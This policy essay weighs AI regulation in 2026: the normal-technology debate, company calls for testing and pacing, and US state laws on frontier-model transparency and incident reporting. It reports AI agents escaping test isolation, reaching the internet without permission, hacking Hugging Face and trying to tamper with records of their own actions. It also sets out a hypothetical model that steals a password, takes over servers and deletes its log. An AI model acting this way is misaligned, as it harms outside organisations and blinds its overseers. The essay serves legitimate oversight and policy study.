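The best-known opponents of drastic action are Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton. In their original essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they recommend that governments reduce uncertainty and build resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They also warn that drastic interventions designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters worse.

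A new AI ability has little economic effect until companies turn it into products, reorganise work around it and comply with regulations, all of which takes time. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden mass unemployment.

Organisations' slow adoption of new technology is a much weaker reason to worry less about attacks, because a criminal doesn't need to reorganise a company before using a new tool. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. For misuse, they rely instead on the claim that defenders can keep up. Automated tools have for years been far better than unaided people at finding software flaws, and anyone could download them. Defenders used them too, often with better access to the systems under test, and software became safer as a result. Kapoor and Narayanan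 admit that the transition was rough, with teenagers able to bring down major websites, and they think government help could plausibly have reduced the damage.

They also object to what governments do with new powers. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal procedures. Their main historical example is encryption. The US government restricted its export, sought built-in access to private messages and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and later administrations undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

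Kapoor and Narayanan expect restrictions on AI to escalate. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the basic techniques of AI are widely known and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A government determined to keep dangerous abilities from the public would soon have to license models and restrict open weights. If secrecy delays the spread of these abilities by only a few months, as they believe, it would not cover the ten-month shortfall in the table above. It could still give defenders time to fix the worst flaws, which is why Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly relaxed about voluntary testing before release.

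Resilience, their alternative, would also take a long time to build. They name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended, and repairing them all will surely take longer than building one testing body. They also complain that the US government is bad at the legislation, funding and coordination that resilience requires. Their case against extraordinary powers therefore does not justify waiting. If anything, it suggests that governments should begin with resilience because it will take the longest.

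Kapoor and Narayanan's latest position is closer to Winter and Bullock's than their reputation suggests. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organisation on 10 November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI abilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects, and that resilience is the most neglected defence. They also want to measure progress towards AI that improves itself.

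The two sides still disagree about that last possibility. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the "normal technology" view holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, and gave self-improvement as an example. Chan and colleagues reply, in effect, that a government can't wait for the discontinuity before preparing for it. Both sides want much the same information and testing to reveal one.

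### What happened when governments acted

In June 2026 the US government intervened against two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over their ability to help with cyberattacks. Both models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). The episode supports both sides. As Winter and Bullock would expect of an unprepared state, the government had few options between tolerating the models and removing them. Its intervention also cut off ordinary customers who had done nothing wrong, which Kapoor and Narayanan would expect of an extraordinary power.

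The next case, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, went better. At the government's request, OpenAI first limited the model to trusted partners so that officials could assess its capabilities. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the public release followed on 9 July. A limited preview is much less disruptive than a worldwide shutdown and takes much less evidence to justify. But it only works if the government already has people who can assess the model when the company makes contact.

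The strongest evidence of misuse of government power is the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which followed a dispute over contract terms. Kapoor and Narayanan cite it as a worrying example of state control. Winter and Bullock say the government appears to be abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. Courts have since disagreed about whether such designations are lawful.

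The government used existing powers in both the June episode and the Pentagon dispute, so Congress can't prevent abuse by declining to pass new AI laws. Still, the record is a good reason not to add broad emergency powers, which Winter and Bullock deliberately left out of their proposals. A power to ban models on vaguely defined grounds would be far more useful for punishing a political opponent than a team that is very good at testing models.

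### How strong is the evidence of danger?

Four kinds of evidence have accumulated, and they differ in how well they show that AI itself is causing or enabling harm.

The agent incidents are the strongest evidence, because AI agents broke into real organisations. In July 2026 about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents were working on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the others. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. They took private information and tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that agents from Anthropic had also broken into companies from an environment that was supposed to be secure.

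These cases show that two leading companies could not reliably contain their own agents, and a company has little reason to exaggerate an incident that embarrasses it. The cases don't show that AI systems want to escape human control, and nobody has reported catastrophic damage.

The record of incidents is probably incomplete for the same reason. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* discusses an incident in May at RubyGems, a public store of code for the Ruby programming language, and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. Both happened before the Hugging Face attack but became known after it. The EU's reporting duty covers some such cases, but LawAI warns that a narrow reading of it would let others go unreported. So a low number of known incidents is poor evidence that agents are under control.

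The flaws that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found in April 2026 are strong evidence that it can detect serious software vulnerabilities, though not evidence of harm. Winter and Bullock quote a report that the model identified "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, many of them critical". A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. In late 2025, Bengio and colleagues could cite only 22 confirmed zero-days found by GPT-5 and seven by GPT-4.1. These counts come from different projects, so they don't give a growth rate, but differences in counting alone can't explain such a large gap.

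Engineers can check whether a reported flaw is real, which makes this evidence better than most benchmark scores. The same discovery can help defenders repair the flaw or attackers exploit it. Which side benefits depends on who gets the model first and how fast software makers issue repairs. Winter and Bullock add that releasing such a capable model without warning would probably have been legal, so the public was relying on Anthropic's judgment.

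Authorities in Britain and Japan reported a rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks in autumn 2026. The harm is real, but AI's share of it is uncertain. Investigators often can't tell whether someone who stole a database used a model, and some of the attacks would have happened without AI. These reports justify spending on ordinary security now, since that helps against every attacker, but they would be a weak basis for restricting any particular model.

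The evidence is weakest for biological weapons, where the possible harm is greatest. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released models with extra safeguards. Bengio and colleagues explain that the companies could neither prove that their models posed a risk nor rule it out. IFP cites more recent research in which models designed working viral genomes and did much better than human virologists at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Specialised biology tools are a separate problem. Only 3% of 375 such tools have any safeguards, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the report by Bengio and colleagues.

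None of this shows that a novice with a chatbot could make a weapon. As Kapoor and Narayanan point out, an attacker must also obtain materials, use special equipment and have practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Governments can also intervene at these later steps without restricting AI, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

However, priorities should depend on how long defences take to build as well as on the strength of the evidence. Software makers can sometimes repair a flaw within days, and Chan and colleagues think that AI could speed up both attack and defence in cybersecurity. Biological defences take longer, because a virus spreads by itself while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person after another. The first conclusive evidence of the danger might also be an outbreak. A government should therefore start on biological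 defences with less proof than it would require for most things, provided that it picks measures such as DNA screening that are also useful against attackers without AI.

### What do the forecasts imply?

Forecasts for automated AI R&D vary by years even among people who expect it soon. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated full automation by 2028. Their companies are trying to achieve it and raise money partly on that prospect, so their estimates should be given somewhat less weight. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from both companies and academics, mention tentative extrapolations in which AI systems can carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. A simple METR model, also cited by IFP, projects that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

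Other experts decline to pick a date. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress slows or stops by 2030, continues at its recent rate, or accelerates dramatically. The available tests of AI research ability give mixed results. Chan and colleagues mention an automated system whose paper passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. Kapoor and colleagues assigned open-ended research to frontier agents, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

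A government can act without deciding which forecast is right. If it began building a testing body in December 2026 and the work took 24 months, the body would open in December 2028, probably too late for the earliest forecasts but well ahead of the 2032 one. Waiting two years to see whether the early forecasts came true would save two years of a fairly small budget, but the body would then open at the end of 2030, too late for any of the early forecasts and with most of its margin before 2032 gone.

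The same uncertainty counts against commitments that require large sacrifices. If a government closed data centres because of a forecast for 2028 and progress then stalled, it would have given up a great deal for nothing. Winter and Bullock suggest conditional rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs. IFP thinks concrete thresholds could help people with different expectations compromise, since someone who believes AI will never automate research gives up little by agreeing to a rule that applies only if it does.

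A rule for acting before harm is certain needs a measurable trigger, and measuring it may be difficult when models behave differently under test. The trigger should also be adjustable without a new law, since SB 1047's $100 million threshold looked sensible in the summer of 2024 but was out of date by January 2025.

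## Who is calling for action, and who objects?

By early December 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies were asking governments to regulate their products and help them slow down. A year earlier, the boldest demand came from outside the industry. In October 2025, a few weeks before the releases of Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supported building it. The signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic did not sign.

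### From disclosure to testing

The companies began with much smaller requests. In 2025 Anthropic supported the disclosure laws in California and New York. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, explains why the company asked only for disclosure. It cites the Collingridge dilemma and argues that the dangers were still too unclear in 2023 and 2024 for well-aimed rules, and that disclosure would produce the evidence for better laws later.

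The turning point for Amodei was Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown software flaws in April 2026. He now wanted governments to regulate frontier models like aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI R&D), and the government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks.

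OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on 2 June. OpenAI also wanted mandatory testing by CAISI before release, but CAISI would only be able to recommend changes. If CAISI missed its deadline, a company could release its model anyway.

Some members of Congress were working on similar proposals. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a June draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI. On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and other members introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the act would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments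 of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size.

### From testing to pacing

Five days later, employees of the frontier companies asked the US government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing. Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development without stopping it. ABC7's headline, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), goes further than the letter, which asks only for the ability to slow down.

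Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatories to the letter on the first day, and the total later reached 1,171. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. These signatories have a great deal of influence over how fast their own companies move, but they told the government that no company could easily slow down alone. The letter appeared soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but its stated concern is that if AI research is automated, it might advance faster than anyone can understand or control.

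Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave both reasons on 12 September. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of the time, but he now thought an extra year or two would be very useful. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents that behaved as badly as OpenAI's but was more capable could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. That forecast is guesswork, although the incident behind it is well documented.

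*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The endorsements varied in strength. *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White) reports that Altman promised to match Anthropic in giving independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk backed the proposal, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called its direction correct but thought parts needed another look. Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported independent evaluators, but wanted companies to spread AI's benefits faster and warned against leaving control to a handful of organisations.

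The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September and called for further measures two months later. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include a waiting period before a new model could help build the next one. On the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal leaves open where the first limit would be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

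Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, which brings them surprisingly close to the 2025 statement. The main remaining difference is that the statement would ban superintelligence until the public agreed to it, while OpenAI would keep advancing as long as the safeguards kept up.

In December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) called for mandatory government testing and for limits on AI systems that do AI research with little human direction. Microsoft also wants legislatures to create emergency powers in advance, including the power to restrict access to compute.

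European proposals have had a different emphasis. For *AI Preparedness*, researchers at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, considered more than forty policy ideas and kept twenty that did well in five scenarios, ranging from stagnation to AI that automates its own improvement. The six most urgent include hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, defending critical infrastructure with AI, and building more data centres. None of the twenty would require AI companies to slow down.

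| Who | When | What they ask | Of whom | Would it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute and signatories | October 2025 | Ban on superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | No one named, but only governments could enforce it | Yes, if enacted |
| CFG | Undated | Twenty measures to prepare Europe | EU institutions and member states | Not by itself; CFG calls them suggestions |
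| OpenAI | 2 June 2026 | CAISI tests before release, annual audits, one federal law in place of state laws on frontier risks | US government | Testing yes, CAISI's advice no |
| Amodei | June 2026 | Outside tests for four dangers, with power to block models | US government | Yes |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | July 2026 | Tools that would make pacing possible | US government | No |
| Amodei, backed by Altman, Hassabis and Musk | 12 September 2026 | Embedded evaluators, then common limits among democracies, then global coordination | AI companies and governments | At first only on companies that volunteer |
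| Amodei | 30 November 2026 | Law on risk assessment, audits, embedded evaluators and pacing | US Congress | Yes |
| OpenAI | 30 November 2026 | Shared limits on AI's capability relative to people | AI companies and society | Unclear |
| Microsoft | December 2026 | Mandatory government testing, limits on autonomous AI research | Governments | Yes |

### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, thinks Amodei's November plan is an obvious case of regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the companies it should control. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that a big lab with a single family of models can absorb the fixed cost of audits and evaluators, but the companies that make the many small custom models businesses increasingly use can't. An audit costing $5 million a year, for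 example, would hardly matter to OpenAI but would take half of a startup's $10 million budget.

This would be a strong objection to a law that covered every model, but most of the proposals are narrower. Amodei's June plan has a compute threshold, OpenAI would test only the most capable systems, and the FRONTIER Act is aimed at a handful of companies. None of these would come close to covering a business that trains a small model on its own data.

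A small company that adapts somebody else's frontier model is a harder case. If the law counts the compute that went into the original, the adapted version might need its own tests, and Sacks would have a point. A company just reaching the frontier would also face the full cost with much less revenue than its rivals. Legislators could reduce both problems by exempting minor adaptations and paying for government tests out of taxes.

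However, VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Broader exemptions for small developers leave more of these models untested.

Some less prominent provisions would help the companies that propose them. OpenAI wants to stop federal agencies from using frontier models that have not passed a recognised safety evaluation, and to tighten export controls on chips. There are security reasons for both measures, but they would also hurt OpenAI's Chinese competitors. Microsoft wants every AI agent to have its own identity, an accountable owner and limited permissions, and it sells software for managing identities and permissions. These may still be good ideas, but legislators should get advice on them from people with no commercial interest in the outcome.

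### China and existing law

Other objectors fear that the United States will lose its lead. The Trump administration called its AI plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. These objectors argue that if American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, America would give up an advantage and the world might be no safer. China's first response in September supported this view. White reports that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, accused American organisations of "fearmongering", and that China had no plans to slow down. In the same week, though, China's minister of state security warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party.

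Amodei shares much of this fear. He rejects a general pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep the export controls on chips. The objection is strongest against pacing, which depends heavily on whether other countries would follow. It hardly applies to disclosure, which takes almost no time. Testing falls in between, because a delay of several weeks matters if the lead is only a few months.

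Others would rely on existing law. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has argued for years that courts, consumer protection and product liability can deal with most harms from AI, and that new regulators would hold back innovation. Existing law works quite well for a defective product or a fraud, where a victim can sue and a company can pay. It works badly for catastrophes such as epidemics, because a court can award damages only after the event and no AI company could pay them.

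Existing law isn't always less burdensome than new law, as Anthropic learned from the export controls in June. A company might well prefer a new law with clear procedures and deadlines.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

Critics who think company proposals are too weak got their best evidence on 16 October, when *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Both bills would have outside evaluators assess the companies, but Anthropic's would let the evaluators certify themselves. To stop a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would need to persuade a federal court, which would have to consider the harm from blocking the model but not the harm from leaving it available. States would also lose the power to suspend a model because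 of catastrophic risk.

In June Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block unsafe models, so the draft looked like a retreat from that position. Hashim says, though, that its provisions are better than the FRONTIER Act's on company security, escapes from test environments and automated AI R&D.

Safety advocates reacted angrily to Anthropic's leaked AI bill, putting the company on the defensive, Gold (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised to change the bill. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that congressional offices had wanted to see its ideas as legal text, and that the draft did not contain everything the company hoped to see in law. Some of the ideas on pacing were too new to include.

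In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that a draft bill isn't a wish list but replies that Anthropic still offered these terms as a starting point for negotiation. In December, Amodei admitted mistakes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he said his team had gone beyond its task and that he had not read the text.

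The draft doesn't fit Sacks's accusation well. A company that wanted to burden its smaller rivals would ask for expensive audits, but the draft's evaluators would certify themselves and compete to be cheap and undemanding. Anthropic seems to have been protecting itself from the government, which is understandable after its dispute with the Pentagon. Legislators need to check whether a company's self-interest has made its proposal too burdensome for competitors or too lenient on the company itself.

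### What do the companies give up?

A proposal is more credible if it requires the proposer to give something up. Anthropic has accepted embedded evaluators and, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It has also adopted a 14-day waiting period before a new model can help improve the next one, though Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. OpenAI says that it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause came at "a real competitive cost".

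These sacrifices are real but fairly small so far. Parekh adds that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading after the November announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence of what investors thought, but it suggests they did not see a serious threat to profits. Amodei had argued in September that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. A leading company would keep its lead if all companies slowed down equally.

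White reports that Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing at about the time Amodei was calling for more outside scrutiny. Whatever the reason, this is a good argument for mandatory tests, since even a company that campaigns for testing may skip a voluntary one.

Employees' pay depends on their companies' success, but some employees want to go further than their employers. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. Those views are hard to explain as a scheme to keep out startups.

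People outside the AI companies also call for disclosure and testing. The Singapore Consensus, Winter and Bullock, and IFP each support at least one of the two, so a legislator can reach these conclusions without trusting Amodei or Altman.

Pacing also has supporters outside the AI companies, and the 2025 statement asks for something much stricter. But the details now under discussion came from the companies. Anthropic proposed the length of the waiting period. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and published its own scores. Independent experts should examine both proposals before anyone writes them into law.

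### The midterm elections

The autumn's appeals initially had little effect in Washington. In September, ABC News reported in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) that neither President Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. In October, Curi wrote in *Washington's message to AI execs* (2026) that lawmakers and the White House saw AI leaders as a growing political liability.

In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and they take control in January 2027. AI was newly prominent in the campaign, though voters heard more about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots than about runaway AI. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that AI decided few races, but that campaign groups backed by the AI industry did poorly and those favouring safety rules did well. It considers strong AI legislation much more likely than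 before.

The new majority's most immediate power is to gather information, because committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's agreement. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects them to do so. But a new law needs President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Bills also expire with the old Congress, so unless the FRONTIER Act passes by early January, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

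The election does not guarantee the companies a friendlier audience. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in the conservative magazine *National Review*, reports that Amodei's latest plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic both want federal legislation to override state laws, but Democrats who campaigned on jobs and electricity bills may want rules on those subjects before they agree.

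## How can governments find out what AI companies are building?

A government usually learns about a new frontier model when the public does, and by then its developer may have been using it for months. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that developers are the first and most sophisticated users of their own models. Developers sometimes run these models with fewer safeguards than customers get. One of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure what the models could do. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests.

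Most of what the public knows about the episode comes from OpenAI and from investigators it chose to admit. An exception is a *New York Times* report, mentioned in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. Governments could learn of such problems earlier by requiring companies to publish documents and report incidents, protecting employees who speak up, or sending in outside examiners.

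### Published safety frameworks

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026 and is the model for laws in New York and Illinois. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue was above $500 million in the previous year.

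A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, when it considers a model too dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. Catastrophic risk means a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. With each new model it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. It may black out trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

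Companies choose how demanding their own frameworks are and can be fined for breaking their promises, so they have a reason to promise little. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. But AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The 30-day rule is useful either way, because under it a large developer in California can't legally weaken its safety commitments quietly. KQED cites a warning from the Future of Life Institute that many developers are doing this.

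Most of these documents concern models that customers can already use. For internal models, SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets. The law doesn't specify what an assessment must contain. Arnold and Llerena warn that rules of this kind reward companies for assessing less. A company that builds a very powerful model for its own research and sells almost nothing would also fall below the revenue threshold, so it would not have to send any summaries.

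### Four laws compared

Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she thought the original imposed broad duties without being specific enough. The final version, signed in March 2026, is much closer to California's law. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July. The state columns below draw on the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and the last column draws on the EU's AI Act and its code of practice.

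| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for registration, January 2028 for frameworks and audits | August 2025 for duties, August 2026 for fines |
| Model threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | More than 10²⁵ operations, for the strictest duties |
| Revenue threshold for main duties | $500 million | Same | Same | None |
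| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

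As of early December 2026, only one of the three state laws, California's, is in operation. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one, so it covers more models. The AI Office can also demand documents from a developer and examine a model itself, while SB 53 gives no Californian agency a comparable power.

The fines differ even more. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $600 million. A state fine could still embarrass a company that advertises its caution, but it won't deter one that is determined to keep something secret.

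A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the RAISE Act, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). If the reporting duties turn out to have gaps, the office may be able to close some of them without waiting for the legislature. California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes.

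### An incident on its way to the government

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". Three of its four categories require physical harm or an actual catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It applies only outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and only if the incident shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

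Suppose that in February 2027 a large Californian developer is testing an unreleased model. The model steals a password, takes over another company's servers for a weekend and deletes part of its own activity log. Nobody gets hurt, and the damage comes to $50,000. Under SB 53, there are six points where information about the incident could stop before it reaches the government.

1. The developer may not notice. The 15-day deadline starts only when it discovers the incident, and part of the log is gone.
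2. The developer may decide that the incident doesn't count. The deleted log looks like deception, but $50,000 in damage is weak proof of increased catastrophic risk, and the company makes the first judgment itself.
3. The report may contain very little. SB 53 asks for the date, the reasons why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use. The state might not learn what instructions the model had, how secure the test was or how long the company took to regain control.
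4. The Office of Emergency Services must review the report, but SB 53 gives it no power to demand the missing log or question engineers.
5. The office may pass the report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but it doesn't have to. CAISI might never see it.
6. The public can't request the report, because SB 53 exempts it from the state's public records law. The incident would appear only in an anonymous yearly summary, probably in January 2028.

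SB 53 lets members of the public file reports, so the company that owned the servers could file one, but the office can ignore it. New York and Illinois have shorter deadlines, but these would make no difference if the developer decided at the second point that it had nothing to report.

The second point has already mattered in practice. At a legislative hearing in August, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A few weeks earlier, Arnold and Llerena had concluded that the case was uncertain. They thought the requirement of increased catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet, and noted that nobody could judge whether there was deception without knowing whether the agents had tried to hide their efforts. A developer therefore can't tell whether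 it must report an incident until the incident has been investigated, but the report is what would prompt an investigation.

Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in areas such as hacking or biology, and security failures, whether or not anyone was harmed. In an emergency, a company could send a brief notice at once and the details after it had dealt with the problem. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports. Arnold and Llerena would also give agencies power to investigate and adjust the rules.

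The obvious drawback is a large number of trivial reports. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company, and an office that receives hundreds of notices a month may miss the important one. But a brief notice takes little time to write or read, and the state could demand a full account of only the most worrying incidents. Companies should clearly have to report a model that breaks out of its test environment and into another company's computers.

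### Employees

An employee can expose a problem that the company has decided not to report. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or a superior about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of SB 53. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and show the reports to directors every quarter, withholding any accusation of wrongdoing from the director it concerns. If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

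These protections are strong but cover few people. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. The final text defines a "covered employee" as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the training computers and sees something alarming probably isn't covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer when reporting a violation of the law. The gap is therefore widest for behaviour that is dangerous but legal, which includes a good deal of frontier AI development.

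Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. It also describes Illinois's anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly summaries as going beyond California's approach, but California's SB 53 already requires all three.

Legal protection only helps if someone competent receives the complaint. The internal warnings at OpenAI apparently reached executives, who set them aside. An employee in that position needs an official outside the company who understands the technical problem and can act on it.

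### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From January 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, though the company can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

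The auditor checks whether the company has complied with SB 315, which includes following its own framework. A company with a dangerous model could pass if its framework was weak enough. Even the state agencies receive only the redacted report. Qualified auditors will also be scarce at first. Latham & Watkins point out that ordinary auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or sufficient independence.

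California is building up a supply of AI auditors but does not yet require anyone to hire them. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two new laws. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme in which the state approves independent verification organisations, with criteria due in May 2027. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029.

Embedded evaluators can see far more than a yearly auditor, but they work on terms the company has agreed to. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and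 publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

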